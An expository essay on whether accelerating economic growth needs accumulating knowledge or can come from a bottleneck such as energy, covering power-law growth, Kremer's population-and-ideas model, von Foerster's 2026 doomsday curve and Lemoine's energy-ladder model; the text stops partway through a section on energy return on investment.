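# Whether accelerating growth needs accumulating knowledge or can come from a single bottleneck, and what this means for self-improving machines

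## How growth can speed up

Growth accelerates when its rate rises. An economy that grows 2% one year, 3% the next and 5% the year after is accelerating, while one that grows 2% every year is not. The leading industrial economies have mostly grown so steadily that economists built much of growth theory around a constant rate. Trammell and Korinek point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) that this constancy looks like a recent anomaly over a longer stretch of history. The world's growth rate rose with the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to insist that it cannot rise again. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas humanity's earliest doublings may have taken millennia. Several researchers have looked for a pattern in that record, including Roodman (2020) in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*.

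Economists disagree about what could raise the growth rate again. Some of the disagreement is about whether it could be raised by factories and robots that build more of themselves, or by AI systems that do AI research. Most of the argument depends on a few definitions and one short equation.

### Growth rates and the power law

A quantity's growth rate is its increase per unit of time as a share of its current size. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Growth at a constant rate is exponential, and its doubling time stays the same however large the quantity becomes. At 10% a year, compounded continuously, the doubling time is about seven years. Exponential growth can also be slow, as in a savings account that earns 1% a year.

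To allow for rates that change, economists often write

dX/dt = kXʳ

Suppose dX/dt = kXʳ, where X is the size of what is growing, dX/dt is the amount it adds per unit of time, k is a positive constant, and the power r measures how strongly size feeds back into further increase. Dividing both sides by X gives a growth rate of kXʳ⁻¹. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as X gets bigger. If r equals 1, the growth rate stays at k and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as a power of X and growth is hyperbolic.

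The table shows how long successive doublings take when k is 0.1, X starts at 1 and time runs in years.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

With r at 2, the growth rate is 0.1 times X, so it starts at 10% a year and rises to 20% when X reaches 2 and 40% when X reaches 4. The solution is X = 10/(10 − t). X doubles after 5 years, again after another 2.5, and again after another 1.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a total of ten years. At year 10 the solution has no finite value, and mathematicians call such a point a finite-time singularity.

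This can happen with a power well below 2. With r at 1.1 and the same starting values, the singularity arrives at year 100. The first two doublings take 6.7 and 6.2 years, compared with 6.9 for each doubling of the exponential, so the two curves would be hard to tell apart at that stage with noisy data.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that any researcher in the field takes the infinity literally. He reads a singularity as physicists often do, as a sign that some effect missing from the model must take over before that date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this type to very long-run estimates of world population and got a singularity on 13 November 2026. The curve matched the past remarkably well, but within a few decades population had begun to fall below it. A hyperbolic model may still be useful over a limited range,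 just as an exponential describes the early spread of a population that later runs out of room. The practical question is how far growth gets before the model fails.

### Machines that make machines

Capital (machines, buildings, equipment) gives the cleanest case of r equal to 1. Suppose that machines can make everything, more machines included, with no workers. Let K be the stock of capital, B the output per unit of capital per year, s the share of output that goes back into building capital, and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. Then

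dK/dt = sBK − δK

Trammell and Korinek use this equation with different letters and interpret B as the number of machines that one machine can build per year. Dividing the equation by K gives a growth rate of sB − δ, which doesn't depend on the size of the stock. If B is 0.5, δ is 0.05 and 40% of output goes into new capital, the stock grows by 15% a year, whether it consists of ten factories or ten million.

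In the standard argument, as Jones (2019) describes it, a firm can double its production of computers by building an equivalent plant across the street and supplying it with equivalent workers and materials. Economists call this constant returns, meaning that twice the inputs give twice the output. Twice as many self-building factories therefore add twice as many new factories each year, so the percentage growth rate stays the same.

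If machines need workers, accumulating capital produces less growth. A second factory that has to share the first one's staff adds less output than the first did. Each new investment adds less output than the last, while wear keeps growing in proportion to the capital stock, so eventually all investment goes into replacement. Without better technology or more people, growth then stops. Full automation removes this limit, but accumulating capital still produces at most exponential growth.

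Reinvesting a larger share of output raises the growth rate. The share s cannot exceed 1, so the stock in the example can grow at 45% a year at most, doubling about every year and a half. This ceiling is the self-reproduction rate, the fastest constant rate at which a stock of self-building machines can grow with given methods if all output goes into making more of them.

A real economy makes thousands of goods that depend on one another, as when machines are made of steel and making steel takes machines, and a single number B leaves this out. The mathematician John von Neumann built a model for the general case, and the ceiling is also called the von Neumann growth rate. In the version that *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) sets out, an economy has a list of processes, each of which turns certain inputs into certain outputs in fixed proportions. For any mix of processes, each good has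 a ratio of the amount produced to the amount used up, and the goal is to find the mix whose lowest ratio is as high as possible. Extra steel cannot make up for a shortage of motors, because each good is counted separately. If the lowest ratio is below one even in the best mix, the system shrinks. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, computes the corresponding rate for an automated economy from US records of what each industry buys from the others.

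In this arithmetic, once an economy has reached its ceiling, growth accelerates only if B rises or wear falls. If B keeps rising, growth becomes faster than exponential. Trammell and Korinek, for example, picture robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. The dispute is largely about what could keep B rising.

### Inputs that spread and inputs that run short

Knowledge is the obvious candidate for speeding up growth because it is non-rival, meaning that any number of factories can use the same design at once without using it up. Machines are rival inputs, since a machine in use at one factory is unavailable to every other. Jones gives the example of a chemical formula for a treatment that saves children's lives. The formula does not become scarcer as more people use it.

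A second computer factory needs its own machines and workers, but the computer doesn't have to be invented again. Doubling the rival inputs alone therefore doubles output, and also making the design twice as productive quadruples it. Economists speak of increasing returns when doubling every input more than doubles output. If a larger economy makes more discoveries, so that B rises in proportion to K, then the term sBK in the capital equation grows as K squared. Ignoring wear, this is the power law with r equal to 2.

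Other inputs can have the opposite effect. A bottleneck is the input or step that limits output at a given moment. How tightly it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above one, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of another, but if it is below one, a scarce input limits output however plentiful the rest are. With two equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, doing ten times as much of one task while the other stays fixed raises output by a factor of about 1.8, and even an unlimited amount of it would only double output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks that limit output in this way "weak links". In their model, total output stays finite even when output of some tasks is infinite, so long as other tasks lag behind.

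### Three ways for a growth rate to rise

A measured growth rate can climb for quite different reasons, and they have different endings.

Feedback with r above 1 is the most dramatic way growth can speed up. The thing that grows raises its own growth rate, and the rate keeps rising for as long as the relation holds. The loop can have several steps. For example, more machines might fund more research, which might yield machines that build faster. Because r is the power for the whole loop, it can be above 1 even if one step has weak returns.

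An economy's growth rate can also rise without any part of the economy accelerating, if a fast-growing part comes to outweigh a slow one. The overall rate is an average of the parts' rates, weighted by size, so it rises as the fast part becomes a larger share of the total. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes this happening in the physical economy as factories that run without people make up more of it. In a simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, an automated sector reinvests everything it makes and also receives a share of the old economy's investment. The overall growth rate rises until it reaches the rate at which the automated sector reproduces itself. A larger share of investment brings the take-off forward but doesn't change that final rate.

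The remaining possibility is a change from outside that raises the growth rate once. In the capital equation, reinvesting more does this, and so does running factories through the night, which raises B. Automation can also work this way. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which a fixed factor such as land earns 5% of income and machines take over the work of people, so that capital's share of income rises from 33% to 95%. Capital grows in line with output, so a given pace of technical improvement raises growth more when capital's share is high. By their formula, technology that improves by 1% a year supports growth of about 1.5% before automation and 20% after it, and the rate is constant in both cases.

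The three can be hard to tell apart in practice. A series of inventions that each raise the growth rate once would look like steady acceleration to someone who watched only total output. It is feedback only if growth brings the next invention sooner, and an observer may not be able to tell that from output alone.

Growth can speed up without being hyperbolic. The acceleration from a shift in the economy's make-up levels off, as does the acceleration from a one-time lift. Even a growth rate that rises forever may not lead to a singularity. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on. By his formula for that pattern, the quantity is more than a thousand times its original size after a year, but it does not become infinite at any date, because its growth rate rises far more slowly than any power of its size. Other growth laws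 also fall between exponential and hyperbolic, and Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the law, measurements over a limited period cannot show whether a singularity lies ahead.

There are three views on what can keep a growth rate rising. On the knowledge view, lasting acceleration needs a general input that keeps growing and that everyone can use at once, because copying machines gives only constant returns. On the single-bottleneck view, one limiting factor can set the pace of the whole economy and raise it as the limit eases. That factor could be the time it takes to build things, or it could be energy, which *Energy and Growth* (Lemoine, 2025) places at the centre of long-run growth. On the weak-link view, which Jones and Tonetti develop, bottlenecks only slow growth, because when one task improves, the tasks that have not improved still limit output.

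## The case that acceleration needs accumulating knowledge

Proponents of the knowledge view extend the example of the second computer factory to a whole economy. If we built an exact copy of the economy, with the same machines and equally skilled workers, output would double without any new inventions. Economists call this the replication argument, and the economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth around it in 1990.

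Let output be F(A, X), where A is knowledge and X is all the machines, workers and materials. Copying everything in X doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If more knowledge raises output even slightly, doubling both A and X more than doubles output (F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X)), which means that returns to A and X together are increasing.

If copying all the machines and workers exactly doubles output, then adding more of them never raises output per unit of input. Any lasting rise in the growth rate has to come from something that wasn't copied. Romer proposed knowledge, because an invention costs the same to make however many people use it, a point that Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, attributes to him and Kenneth Arrow. A bigger economy that spends the same share of its resources on research therefore produces more inventions, and everyone in it can use them.

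This is not enough to predict that growth will accelerate, because increasing returns might be too weak or the extra output might never go back into research. A prediction requires a model of the whole loop, from research to output and back to research.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer's model has the loop in its simplest form. It describes a farming world in which output Y depends on technology A, population p and land T. He suggests a third as a generous estimate of land's share of income, and with that value

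Y = A · p^(2/3) · T^(1/3)

Land is fixed, so T can be set to 1. If the population doubles while technology stays the same, output rises by only 59%, and income per person falls by about a fifth.

In the model, as in Thomas Malthus's theory, population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) describes the consequence as the central hypothesis of Malthusian theory, which is that before industry, better technology raised incomes only temporarily and eventually produced a larger population that was not significantly richer. Income per person here is A/p^(1/3). If it always returns to the same level, population has to rise with the cube of technology, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

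Then come the ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and since everyone can use all of them, technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

growth rate of A = g · p

where g measures how inventive the average person is. Population grows three times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is 3gp, and

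dp/dt = 3gp²

This is the power law with r equal to 2. More people have more ideas, the ideas produce more food, and the food supports more people. The loop continues even though the amount of land is fixed, because better technology more than makes up for the lack of new land.

The prediction applies to the whole area over which ideas travel, not to single countries. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was richer because it had the skills and institutions to use technology mostly invented elsewhere.

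### When ideas get harder to find

A growth rate of technology proportional to the number of people is hard to square with the last century. The number of researchers has risen enormously and the growth rate of the leading economies hasn't. Charles Jones proposed a more flexible equation for ideas in the 1990s. In the general form that Kremer adopts, and with the letters most economists now use, it is

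dA/dt = g · p^λ · A^φ

The power λ (lambda) measures how much a larger research effort adds. If people duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1 and twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress. λ could also be above 1 if people in larger populations specialise more and learn more from one another. The power φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. At φ = 1, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate. If φ is below 1, the same number of researchers produces a smaller and smaller percentage improvement as technology advances, which is what economists mean when they say ideas are getting harder to find.

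Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of g · p^λ / A^(1−φ). With φ below 1, that rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same pace. In the long run, technology therefore grows at λn/(1−φ), where n is the population's growth rate. If λ is 1, φ is 0 and the population grows by 1% a year, technology also grows by 1% a year. If the population is constant, technology's growth rate falls towards zero. Economists call such models semi-endogenous.

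Growth fails to accelerate there only because n is set from outside the model. In the farming world, population responds to technology, so under the new equation the growth rate of population is proportional to p^(λ − (1−φ)/3). This rate still rises with population whenever λ is greater than (1−φ)/3. If λ is 1, that holds for any φ above −2. A φ of −2 is a harsh assumption, because each time technology doubles, the same number of people improve it at an eighth of the previous percentage rate. Even then, growth is still exponential.

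Kremer estimates both powers by assuming that modern technology grows 2% a year while population grows 1%, and that in the past the population growth rate was proportional to population. This gives φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5. With these values, ideas get harder to find, but the loop is still more than strong enough for growth to accelerate.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives a more general condition. Growth accelerates if there are increasing returns to all the inputs that increase because output increases, which he calls accumulable, taken together. The farming world meets this condition. Doubling the population multiplies output by 2^(2/3) directly and, in the long run, multiplies technology by 2^(λ/(1−φ)). Output therefore more than doubles if λ/(1−φ) is above 1/3, which is equivalent to the condition in the previous paragraphs. On Kremer's estimates,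 λ/(1−φ) is 2.

The same test explains why growth stopped accelerating. In the demographic transition, richer families began to have fewer children instead of more. Davidson dates the break to about 1880. From then on, more output no longer led to more people, so labour stopped being an accumulable input. Capital could still accumulate, but if it earns a third of income, doubling it alone raises output by only 26%. Research still depended on the number of researchers, which grew for other reasons. Growth in income per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year, with more researchers making up for harder problems.

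On this account, the steady growth of the last 150 years is unusual and depends on a growing research workforce. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report gives semi-endogenous models about a 75% chance of being the right explanation for it, and they imply slower growth as population growth declines this century. The alternatives tend to need a parameter to have an exact value, such as φ = 1, because output heads towards infinity if the value is slightly higher and growth dies away if it is slightly lower. The feedback loop could also resume if something other than people did the research, which is why economists put AI labour into Jones's equation.

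### What the population series shows

Kremer tested his model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. In his simplest regression, each extra billion people goes with a population growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher, and population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. If population had followed that rule from 1960, when it was 3 billion, it would have become infinite after about 63 years, in 2023.

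He obtained similar results from three other sets of population estimates. Not every rising quantity would fit this well. The calendar year also rises throughout, but it explains almost nothing, because it rises evenly while population and its growth rate both shot up at the end.

Averages over long stretches of his series show where the pattern holds.

| Period | Population at start | Average growth a year |
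|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 4 million | 0.009% |
| 4000 BC–AD 1 | 7 million | 0.08% |
| AD 1–1600 | 170 million | 0.07% |
| 1600–1800 | 545 million | 0.25% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 million | 0.59% |
| 1900–1960 | 1.6 billion | 1.0% |
| 1960–1990 | 3.0 billion | 1.9% |

The growth rate rises roughly in step with population from AD 1 onwards, but not before. There were 24 times as many people in AD 1 as in 4000 BC, yet population grew no faster over the next sixteen centuries than it had over the previous four thousand years.

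This failure barely affects the regression's fit, because growth rates of less than a tenth of a percent are tiny beside those of the twentieth century. Kremer sees this as an advantage, since an early estimate may be far off in proportion while its absolute error is small. He's right about the errors, but it also means that a good overall fit is weak evidence about ancient history. One version of his regression shows some sign of a break around 200 BC, with faster growth before that date than the model predicts. He suggests that the settlement of new land and biological evolution might explain it.

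His other test compares separate regions, so it doesn't depend on the time series. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions and almost entirely cut them off from one another. If the regions began with similar technology and with populations in proportion to their land, the largest should have had the most inventors and advanced fastest.

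| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

In 1500, just after Columbus re-established contact, the ranking of four regions by technology matched their ranking by land area. Kremer calculates that if size had nothing to do with technology, the chance of this match would have been 1 in 24. The chance falls to 1 in 120 if we include Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land and whose last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. A small population may even fail to maintain the knowledge it has. In Tasmania, archaeologists have found bone tools that later generations no longer knew how to make.

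The comparison is striking, but it has only four or five data points. A larger landmass also has more species of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on ideas. The model also predicts the ranking better than the densities themselves. With inventiveness set high enough to reach the actual density of Europe, Asia and Africa in 1500, the model gives the Americas about 0.06 people per square kilometre, a sixth of the estimate in the table. That level of inventiveness is also more than six times what the world population series suggests. Kremer attributes part of the gap to poor data on starting populations and differences in land quality.

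### The date that passed

Von Foerster's forecast of an infinite population was the most public test of this kind of growth. He and his colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. Their formula takes the number of years left until population becomes infinite, raises it to the power 0.99, and divides 179 billion by the result. They had no economic model, but guessed that people who communicate can form a coalition against nature, so that a larger population does better instead of worse.

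The date came out as late 2026, give or take five and a half years. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Population data refute the formula, which gives about 76 billion people for the middle of 2024, while the United Nations (2024) put the figure for that year at 8.2 billion. The day passing uneventfully doesn't refute it, because the margin of error extends years beyond 2026.

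The formula stayed accurate for longer than one might expect. For 1990 it gives a population of 5.0 billion, close to the actual count of 5.3 billion. According to *Another Doomsday?* (International Business Times UK, 2026), it came closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and actual population only began to fall behind it around 1993. But the growth rate had peaked in 1963, at just over 2% a year, according to UN estimates reported in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). By 2020 it was below 1%. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), under the formula the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, when it was actually growing by less than 1% a year. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in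 the mid-2080s.

So the population kept fitting a hyperbola for three decades after the mechanism behind it had stopped working. Checking whether a total still lies on a curve could miss the end of accelerating growth, which shows up earlier in the growth rate.

Supporters of the knowledge view have an explanation for why population growth slowed. In Kremer's full model, population can't adjust instantly to better technology, so as technology improves faster, births fall behind and income per person gradually rises. Past a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer, and population growth declines. Famine and overcrowding play no part in the model's slowdown, and they didn't cause the actual one. The explanation is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because Kremer was writing in 1993, after thirty years of slowdown.

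Other researchers see a more general fault. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in the Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, thinks von Foerster turned a passing demographic change into a timeless law. In the same article, the population expert Dalkhat Ediev says the formula fits exceptionally well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. That is about 350 years, far less than two millennia.

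### One mechanism or several

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, doubts both the early data and the idea that one continuous mechanism drove growth throughout. Nobody took anything like a census for most of the period. Kremer's figures from before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology, and Garfinkel thinks such data can't show whether growth was already accelerating in the run-up to the Industrial Revolution. He also argues that Kremer's regressions establish little more than that the growth rate has increased, which was already known. He thinks it more likely that growth in each era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed. He considers radiocarbon dating better evidence, and it points to distinct accelerations in different regions as farming arrived.

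Some of these worries have answers. Kremer notes that random errors in the data would hide the pattern rather than create it. If the estimate for one century is too low, growth into the next looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly, the reverse of what he predicts. The scholars who compiled his main series also had a different pattern in mind, with jumps after great inventions and plateaus in between.

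David Roodman, who fitted his own model to the history of world output, replied to Garfinkel that the growth rate need not rise in exact proportion to size, because any positive relation between the two leads to a singularity if it continues. He estimates that since 10,000 BC the growth rate of output has risen with about the 0.55 power of its size. But he conceded that the model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10% chance of output as high as it was in 1820. The Industrial Revolution was therefore somewhat unlikely under the model, and Roodman accepts that growth may speed up in episodes.

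Hanson (2000) describes the history of world output as a sequence of exponential phases (hunting, farming and then industry), each much faster than the last. This model fits the flat stretch between 4000 BC and 1600 better than a smooth hyperbola does, but it needs more parameters, and no accepted theory generates such phases from a simple rule. It is difficult to choose between the two by goodness of fit because they share much of their evidence. Hanson explains that his series comes from the economist Brad De Long, who used the same early population estimates as Kremer and inferred output for the missing centuries partly from population growth.

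The physicist Yakovenko reaches a conclusion somewhere between them. *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* refits population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and finds that growth was exponential at first, gradually became faster than exponential, and turned hyperbolic only around 1700.

Growth in phases weakens the claim that a single loop has been raising the growth rate ever since the ice age. It doesn't rule out much faster growth in the future. Hanson extrapolated from the few transitions we know of and suggested that the next phase might double output in days or weeks.

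The economists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott offered a mechanism for one such transition in 2002. Their model economy has an older way of producing that needs land and a newer way that needs only workers and capital. Both improve at constant rates set outside the model. At first the newer way is too unproductive to use, and income per person stays flat, as Malthus described. Once the newer way becomes worth using, workers and capital move into it, land stops limiting production, and income per person starts to grow. The growth rate rises because the economy escapes the limit of a fixed input, as when coal replaced firewood, and then settles at a new constant level.

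This rival explanation is the strongest challenge to the knowledge view, because it produces an industrial revolution without any feedback from population to ideas. It still needs knowledge to accumulate, since both methods have to improve, but the pace can be constant because the acceleration comes from removing a constraint. However, a model with continuous feedback can also produce what looks like a sudden break. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) presents a growth model that matches thousands of years of almost flat living standards followed by a dramatic rise within two centuries. A break in income is therefore poor evidence against a continuous mechanism.

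On balance, the record supports a link between the number of people and the growth of technology over the last few centuries, and perhaps the last two thousand years, but not one equation for all of history. The flat stretch in Kremer's own series lasts more than five thousand years, so it is hard to dismiss as noise.

### Research spread over more products

In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Philip Trammell sets out another explanation for why a growing number of researchers has not raised the growth rate. In second-wave models, ideas for improving a given product don't get harder to find, but a larger population develops more kinds of product, so the number of researchers working on each one stays the same. Every product improves at a constant rate, and the economy grows exponentially even if the population doesn't grow.

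The products multiply for commercial reasons. Someone who develops an idea has to recover the cost, and usually needs a patent or a trade secret to do it. That gives an entrepreneur more reason to launch a slightly different product than to improve someone else's.

Economists haven't settled which explanation is right. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that steady progress took more and more research even on individual goods, which favours the view that ideas get harder to find. But Philippe Aghion and colleagues have since pointed out that when a product becomes too difficult to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that still has room for improvement.

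Trammell himself thinks that harder ideas account for most, but not all, of the slowdown in progress per researcher. He also finds that in the second-wave models, research is so productive when it concentrates on a few products that a country could grow far faster by making fewer kinds of things and putting all its researchers on those. In almost all of these models, shrinking the range quickly enough produces infinite output in as short a time as one likes. No country, company or foundation seems to have noticed this opportunity, which suggests that something is wrong with the models.

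Trammell sees two possible explanations, with opposite implications for acceleration. One is that the economy really has been this wasteful, with researchers constantly duplicating each other's work. In that case, anyone who could coordinate research could have achieved hyperbolic growth all along. He finds this much less plausible than the other explanation, which is that crowding more researchers onto one product achieves very little. In the extreme case, there is a maximum rate at which anyone can improve a production process, however many researchers work on it. For example, even a brilliant team could not double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes.

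With a speed limit of this sort, knowledge would still accelerate growth, but there would be no singularity. The growth rate would rise forever, yet output would be finite on every date. Suppose that machines build more machines without human help, that their stock grows by 10% a year at first, and that better designs can raise this growth rate by at most a fiftieth each year, so from 10% to 10.2% in the first year. If designs improve at that limit, the stock is growing by 20% a year after 35 years and by 40% after 70. In the hyperbolic example with r equal to 2, growth also started at 10% but reached 20% after five years and 40% after seven and a half.

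### Knowledge, or increasing returns from anywhere

In the algebra, A stands for whatever raises the output of given people and land, so Kremer's loop would run the same way if the extra output came from something other than knowledge. Large populations can specialise more finely, and large plants can be more efficient than small ones. For example, a pipe twice as wide carries at least four times as much but needs only about twice the material for its wall. Factories may also get better at making things by making more of them, though what they gain is still a kind of knowledge.

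A bigger plant is more efficient only up to a point. Once a firm's plants reach the best size, it expands by building more of them, so the replication argument applies and returns are constant again. Gains from specialisation may also run out once each task has its own specialist. A design has no such limit, since the millionth factory benefits from it as much as the second. This is a reason to expect knowledge to be the most durable source of increasing returns, but it doesn't show that knowledge is the only source or that other sources can't matter for a long time.

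Growth can accelerate without a loop with increasing returns. In Trammell and Korinek's example of self-multiplying robots, it accelerates even if technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the economy. Knowledge accumulates in this case, but it doesn't have to accumulate any faster as the economy grows. The result is fragile, because if land earns a fixed share of income, as in their other example, growth is only exponential.

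Kremer himself acknowledges a possible exception to the knowledge view. In a footnote about why productivity growth held steady after the Second World War, he says that invention may no longer have been the key constraint and that some rival input may have taken its place. If so, more of that input would have raised growth, but more ideas would not have.

Calling every such change "knowledge" would make the view true by definition. A cheaper way to generate power is a discovery, but running a factory through the night also raises the growth rate of self-building machines, and it is hardly a discovery. The replication argument shows that making more copies of the same thing in the same way cannot raise the growth rate, but it doesn't establish how long the copying takes. Two factories make twice as much as one however long the second took to build, but an economy that can build its next factory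 in a month can grow far faster than one that needs ten years.

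## The case that energy sets the growth rate

Building a factory takes energy, and so does building the power station that runs it. If the energy supply takes longer to multiply than anything else, it limits how fast everything else can grow. In *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, Lemoine (2025) examines how far energy alone could drive growth. He adds energy to a standard growth model, sets technical progress to zero and compares four energy sources.

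In the model, output Y depends on labour L, capital K and energy E. With the income shares that he uses in his simulations,

Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.25 · E^0.05

In the model, technology A stays constant, population grows, and people save a fixed share of output. Doubling labour, capital and energy together doubles output, while doubling energy alone raises it by only about 3.5%. Growth depends on whether energy can keep up with population, which depends on how people get more energy.

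| Source | How people get more of it | Output per head without technical progress |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass, such as wood and crops | Work the same land harder | Falls |
| Coal | Open more mines | Constant |
| Oil and gas | Drill more wells | Constant or falls |
| Solar panels | Make more panels | Constant, falls or rises |

Biomass grows on land, and the amount of land is fixed. As population grows, there is less land per person, so output per head falls unless technology improves. If energy accounts for 10% of income, land contributes half of what goes into energy, and population grows by 1% a year, technology has to improve by only 0.05% a year to hold output per head steady.

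Coal removes this drag because people can open new mines. As long as good seams remain, or discoveries keep up with population, twice the miners and machines produce twice the coal. Output per head then holds steady without technical progress, but it can't rise. If capital and energy per head each grew by 1%, output per head would grow by only 0.3%, because labour per head would stay the same. Savings from that output could not keep capital per head growing by 1%.

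Oil takes labour, machines and energy to reach, but then flows under its own pressure. Output per head can hold steady here too, but it falls if drilling needs energy that nothing else can replace and the wells yield too little. Keeping up with population growth would then take more energy for drilling than the whole economy produces. In Lemoine's simulation of this case, output per head declines by 0.03% a year. If energy easily replaces labour and machines in drilling, very productive wells can also lower output per head, because drillers use up deposits faster than anyone finds new ones. In his simulation of that case, the decline is about 0.3% a year.

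### How solar panels could sustain growth

Solar panels also produce energy for years after the initial investment, but factories make them, so there is no deposit to run out. They need sunny land, which Lemoine thinks will remain plentiful for a long time. But if making panels still takes workers, output per head can at best hold steady, as with coal. Lasting growth is possible only if the number of workers stops limiting panel production, and Lemoine finds two ways this can happen.

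One is for energy to replace the other inputs in making panels. If the elasticity of substitution is above one and panels yield enough, energy eventually crowds out labour and capital, and the energy supply follows

dE/dt = (sb − λ)E

Here s is the share of energy that goes into making panels, λ is the share of panels that wears out each year, and b is how much a unit of energy put into panels adds to the yearly supply. This is the equation for self-building machines, with energy in place of capital. The condition is demanding. For drilling and mining, Lemoine cites an estimate of 0.42 for the elasticity between energy and the other inputs, well below one, though he calls it noisy.

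The other way is for robots to make the panels, and for robots and energy to make more robots. Neither step then needs workers. Growth also no longer requires energy to replace machinery easily, since an elasticity of substitution of one is enough. Panels and robots must grow at the same rate, because a shortage of either holds back the other. Lemoine points out that earlier work on self-replicating robots generally ignored the energy they need to operate, and that scarce energy would tend to stop their growth.

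In both cases the long-run growth rate is constant. It depends on how productive panels and robots are and how quickly they wear out, but not on how many there are. The model therefore shows that exponential growth could continue without new knowledge, but it doesn't produce acceleration.

Growth is also slow in Lemoine's simulation with substitutable energy, where output per head rises by 0.2–0.3% a year. Even when robots make the panels in his model, people still make the final goods. Energy earns only 5% of income. By his formula, energy per head has to grow by 15% a year to raise output per head by 1%. If machines also replaced the workers who make final goods, output would grow as fast as energy.

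### From wood to solar, and the argument about coal

Lemoine also describes how an economy moves from one energy source to the next. Before it can use a new source, it has to pay a one-time cost per person to find the source, learn to use it and refit its machinery. He assumes this cost is lowest for coal, higher for oil and highest for solar power.

An economy that runs on wood may never produce enough to pay for oil drilling or solar research. But in some places, coal seams were visible from the surface. Coal could raise output enough to pay for oil drilling, and a steam engine powered the drill for the first oil wells. Oil could then raise output enough to pay for solar power. On this account, the world may have needed fossil fuels to reach solar power.

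The argument shows that such a climb is possible for some set of costs, but it doesn't include an estimate of the actual costs. In a December 2025 revision, Lemoine replaced it with a numerical study of climate policy that was still unfinished. The one-time costs also include a good deal of knowledge, such as how to keep water out of mines and how to turn light into electricity. Technology stays fixed while the economy uses any one energy source, but moving to the next source takes discoveries, so a supporter of the knowledge view could fairly say that the climb depends on them. Still, each discovery has to be made only once, which is a weaker requirement than a stock of knowledge that keeps growing.

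Economic historians have long disagreed about whether coal caused the Industrial Revolution. E. A. Wrigley, Kenneth Pomeranz and Robert Allen attribute growth to the change in energy supply, whereas Joel Mokyr, Gregory Clark and David Jacks argue that energy wasn't critical. Lemoine takes a middle position. He thinks something else may have driven growth, while coal allowed it to continue by keeping population growth from eroding living standards.

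The way coal mining expanded fits his account. Wrigley argues that output per worker was static from 1700 to 1900, and Roger Fouquet writes that the industry grew mainly by applying existing methods with more men and in more seams. The model assumes this kind of expansion by copying.

The size of the effect also suggests that coal permitted growth. Even if energy earned 30% of income before coal, land contributed half of that share, and population grew by 1% a year, escaping the shortage of land would be worth only as much as technical progress of 0.15% a year. Growth in the leading economies later settled at about 2% a year. But the model leaves out any effect of energy on invention, as Lemoine acknowledges. Steam engines kept coal mines dry, so mining may have given people a reason to build better engines. If coal caused the Industrial Revolution, it probably did so through effects of this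 kind.

### Energy returned, and how soon

Energy analysts judge a source by its energy return on energy invested (EROI), the energy it yields per unit of energy spent getting it. Lemoine's calibration uses averages of about 11 for electricity from gas, 9 for coal and 8 for solar panels. Some analysts fear a "net energy cliff", where producing energy takes so much energy that too little remains for everything else. Estimates of the lowest EROI a society can live on range from 1.1 to 15.

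Lemoine uses a version of the ratio for the whole economy at one moment. He takes the energy invested in new supply, adds the increase in supply, and divides the total by the energy invested. It follows that

growth rate of energy supply = (EROI − 1) × share of energy reinvested

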